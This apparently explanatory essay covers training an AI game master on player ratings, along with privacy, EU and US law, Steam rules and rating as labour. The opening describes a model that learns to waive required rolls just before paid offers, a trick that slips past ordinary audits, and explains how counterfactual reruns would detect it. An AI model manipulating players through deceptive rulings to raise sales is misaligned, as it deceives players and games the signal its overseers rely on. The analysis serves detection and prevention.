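An ordinary audit would probably miss this. If one required roll in 20 comes just before an offer, the overall share of waived rolls rises only from 10% to 12%. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings won't reveal it either, since players enjoy landing safely. To detect it, the studio needs to rerun the same logged situations with and without the upcoming offer in the model's input and compare the rulings.

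The practice differs from a shop giving out free samples to put customers in a good mood, a comparison its defenders could make, because customers know they are getting a sample, while the player thinks the rules decided the leap. If the game's shop sold revivals instead of climbing gear, the incentive would reverse, and the game master could earn more by killing characters.

The best protection is to keep purchases out of the reward and upcoming offers out of the model's input. Even then, if managers compare ten versions of the game master and release whichever leads to the most purchases, they would be selecting for the same behaviour that training on purchases would encourage.

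### AI Dungeon and the reading of private stories

Training on ratings also requires the text that players rated, some of which is private. The best-known dispute over such text in a language-model game began with moderation. AI Dungeon originally ran on OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful version in the summer of 2020 (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). OpenAI later learned that some players were using the game to generate sexual content involving children. After OpenAI raised the problem, Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April 2021, Utah Business reports.

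Latitude hadn't told players about the test. The filter also blocked harmless text, such as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", an example given by TechSpot. Latitude then said in a statement quoted by Vice that it reviewed flagged content to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Players realised that staff could read stories they had thought were private. One, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game's help, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. According to the copy of that article in the AI Incident Database, upset players accepted that the company should police public content but objected to its reading private fiction.

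Latitude later conceded much of this. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that the automatic system wrongly banned some players, and that many weren't at fault for the offending content because the model had been fine-tuned on data containing unsafe material. Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes the company's announcement of a new approach, agreed with OpenAI, that would flag fewer stories by mistake.

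In a separate leak in May 2021, somebody posted about 100 fragments of AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a company that worked for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. Latitude had never hired that company, and its players had no reason to know the company existed.

AI Dungeon now promises that it never moderates unpublished single-player stories and that no human reviews cases in which the model reaches a safety limit. A studio that makes a similar promise has to reconcile it with auditing, because an expert who grades 200 rulings from the log reads what players typed. The studio could exclude private sessions from both training and human review, and check them only with scripts that compare the narration with the dice. The drawback is that nobody would check the judgement behind the rulings in those sessions.

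### What players should know and be able to refuse

A short notice beside the first rating button could cover most of what matters:

- A thumb may help train future versions of the game master.
- The studio stores the surrounding turns with the thumb, and staff or named suppliers may read them.
- The studio deletes the text after a stated period, such as 12 months.
- Deleting an account removes its data from future training, but not from versions already released.

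Players who refuse to share their data should lose nothing in the game. Refusal also needs to cover implicit signals such as retries and quits, which players produce even if they never rate anything. A single switch for "improving the game" is too coarse, since someone may be happy to share a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but not the story around it. Anthropic's session rating for Claude Code stores a number and no transcript, which shows that a company can collect ratings without the surrounding text.

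Anonymising the log only partly protects players. Chai published the conversations from its study in anonymised form, but removing account names doesn't remove what people type about themselves.

A rating is harder to delete after training because it has slightly changed many weights, and nobody can isolate its effect. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain without it. This would be extremely expensive for a large chatbot, but a training run on a few thousand ratings is small. A studio that starts each update from the original base model, instead of its last fine-tuned version, can leave out deleted ratings every time. It also has to rebuild the reward model without them and eventually discard the old model versions it keeps for rollbacks.

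### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a rating-trained game master if the studio offers the game to people in the EU and can link ratings or logs to a person, for instance through an account. The studio needs a legal basis, usually the player's consent or its own "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the player's interests. Article 13 requires the studio to tell players why it uses their data, who receives it and how long it keeps it. Article 17 lets players have their data erased in certain cases, and Article 21 lets them object to processing based on legitimate interest.

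The law is unsettled on whether the right to erasure covers a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how likely someone is to extract personal data from it. Someone is unlikely to extract a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone, but they might extract a name that a player typed into a story.

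The law may soon become more favourable to developers. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on changing the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, the amended law would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, though people would keep the right to object. Health data and other sensitive categories could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs. These limits matter for role-play, where players may write about illness or sexuality.

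None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. The privacy group noyb attacked the Council's plan in a statement titled *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*.

### Manipulation and disclosure under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, subject to the same tests of distortion and harm. These bans have applied since February 2025, and they contain no exemption for games.

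One lenient ruling before a $10 offer would probably not cause significant harm. A game master that repeatedly steered children or people in debt towards purchases would come much closer to that threshold. Under the Act's recitals, a company needn't intend the harm. It is less clear whether a trick the model learned from sales data, without anyone planning it, counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

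Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A game advertised as having an AI game master should meet this requirement easily, but in an online world full of human players, a language-model character could be mistaken for a person. The original timetable applied this duty from 2 August 2026. Amendments that received final approval in June moved some of the Act's deadlines, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so studios should check dates against the amended text. The duty to disclose that ratings train the model comes from the GDPR, not Article 50.

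### Children's data in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and its rule (together, COPPA) apply to online services directed at children under 13 and to services whose operators know they are collecting such a child's data. This includes services that train a game master on those children's ratings. The operator generally needs verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information, which includes names and persistent account identifiers.

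The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule in 2025, with a general compliance deadline of 22 April 2026. Operators now need a written retention policy and can't keep children's data indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosure for training AI isn't integral. This affects any studio that sends children's logs to an outside company to train a model.

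The rule is less clear about training inside the studio. It lets operators use an identifier without consent to support a service's "internal operations", including analysing how the service functions, but this may not cover fine-tuning a game master. The exception wouldn't cover personal details that a child types into the story.

US regulators have required companies to delete trained models as well as data. In a 2022 settlement, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy algorithms derived from data they had collected unlawfully from children. A studio under a similar order could lose its game master if it couldn't rebuild the model without the unlawfully collected data.

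### California's companion-chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. This definition could easily include a travelling companion that remembers the player's troubles, but not a judge that only decides whether a leap needs a roll.

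The law exempts a bot that is a feature of a video game only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. Many scripted characters would qualify. A language model that a player can persuade to talk about depression may not, even if the studio instructed it to stay in character. It's also unclear whether a fictional knight talking about his grief counts as discussing mental health. Training on ratings can make a model more likely to go off topic, because players rarely reward it for refusing.

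A company outside the exemption must publish and follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second statute in September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though most duties start that July. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that the statute keeps the earlier definition and game exemption. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those who admit children must switch off lasting conversational memory by default and assess risks before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. A studio that retrains every month will need to know whether each update counts as a substantial modification.

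The June draft of this law came close to regulating the training target. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences mainly to optimise engagement. It would have required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children and stop chatbots from asking them to spend money. The Legislature amended the bill again before passing it, so a studio should work from the enacted wording.

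### Steam's disclosure rules

Steam's policy covers any game sold there whose AI writes text during play. Valve requires the developer to describe the guardrails that stop the model from producing illegal content. It also refuses games that generate adults-only sexual content during play. A January 2026 revision exempted tools such as coding assistants from disclosure, but Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that Valve still asks whether a game generates images, audio, text or other content during play.

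Steam's policy has no specific question about training on players' ratings. Developers must contact Steam Support to change their answers after approval, but the page doesn't specify whether a retrained model calls for new answers. If retraining weakens a guardrail the developer described to Valve, the safest course is to report the change.

### Is rating unpaid labour?

Companies pay annotators to judge outputs, but a player who presses thumbs-down gives a similar judgement for free. The studio keeps the model trained on these ratings and may charge the same player to use it. If annotators charged 15 cents a rating, 20,000 ratings would cost the studio $3,000, and a player who gave 20 of them would be owed only $3.

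There are reasons not to pay players for ratings. Players have long given developers free feedback through reviews, bug reports and forum complaints. Pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is optional and takes a second, and the player may get a better game. Payment could also make the ratings worse by attracting people who press buttons at random or open extra accounts. Player ratings aren't a full substitute for an annotator's judgement. In Meta's BlenderBot 3 study, a smaller set of paid ratings trained a better reward model than a much larger set from users.

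Giving an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one's own game seems closer to ordinary participation than to work. The case for payment becomes much stronger when a studio asks players to compare pairs of narrations for an hour or grade rulings from strangers' games, because they are doing an annotator's job instead of playing. Collecting implicit signals raises less concern about labour because it requires no extra work from players, but it raises more concern about consent because they never chose to contribute.
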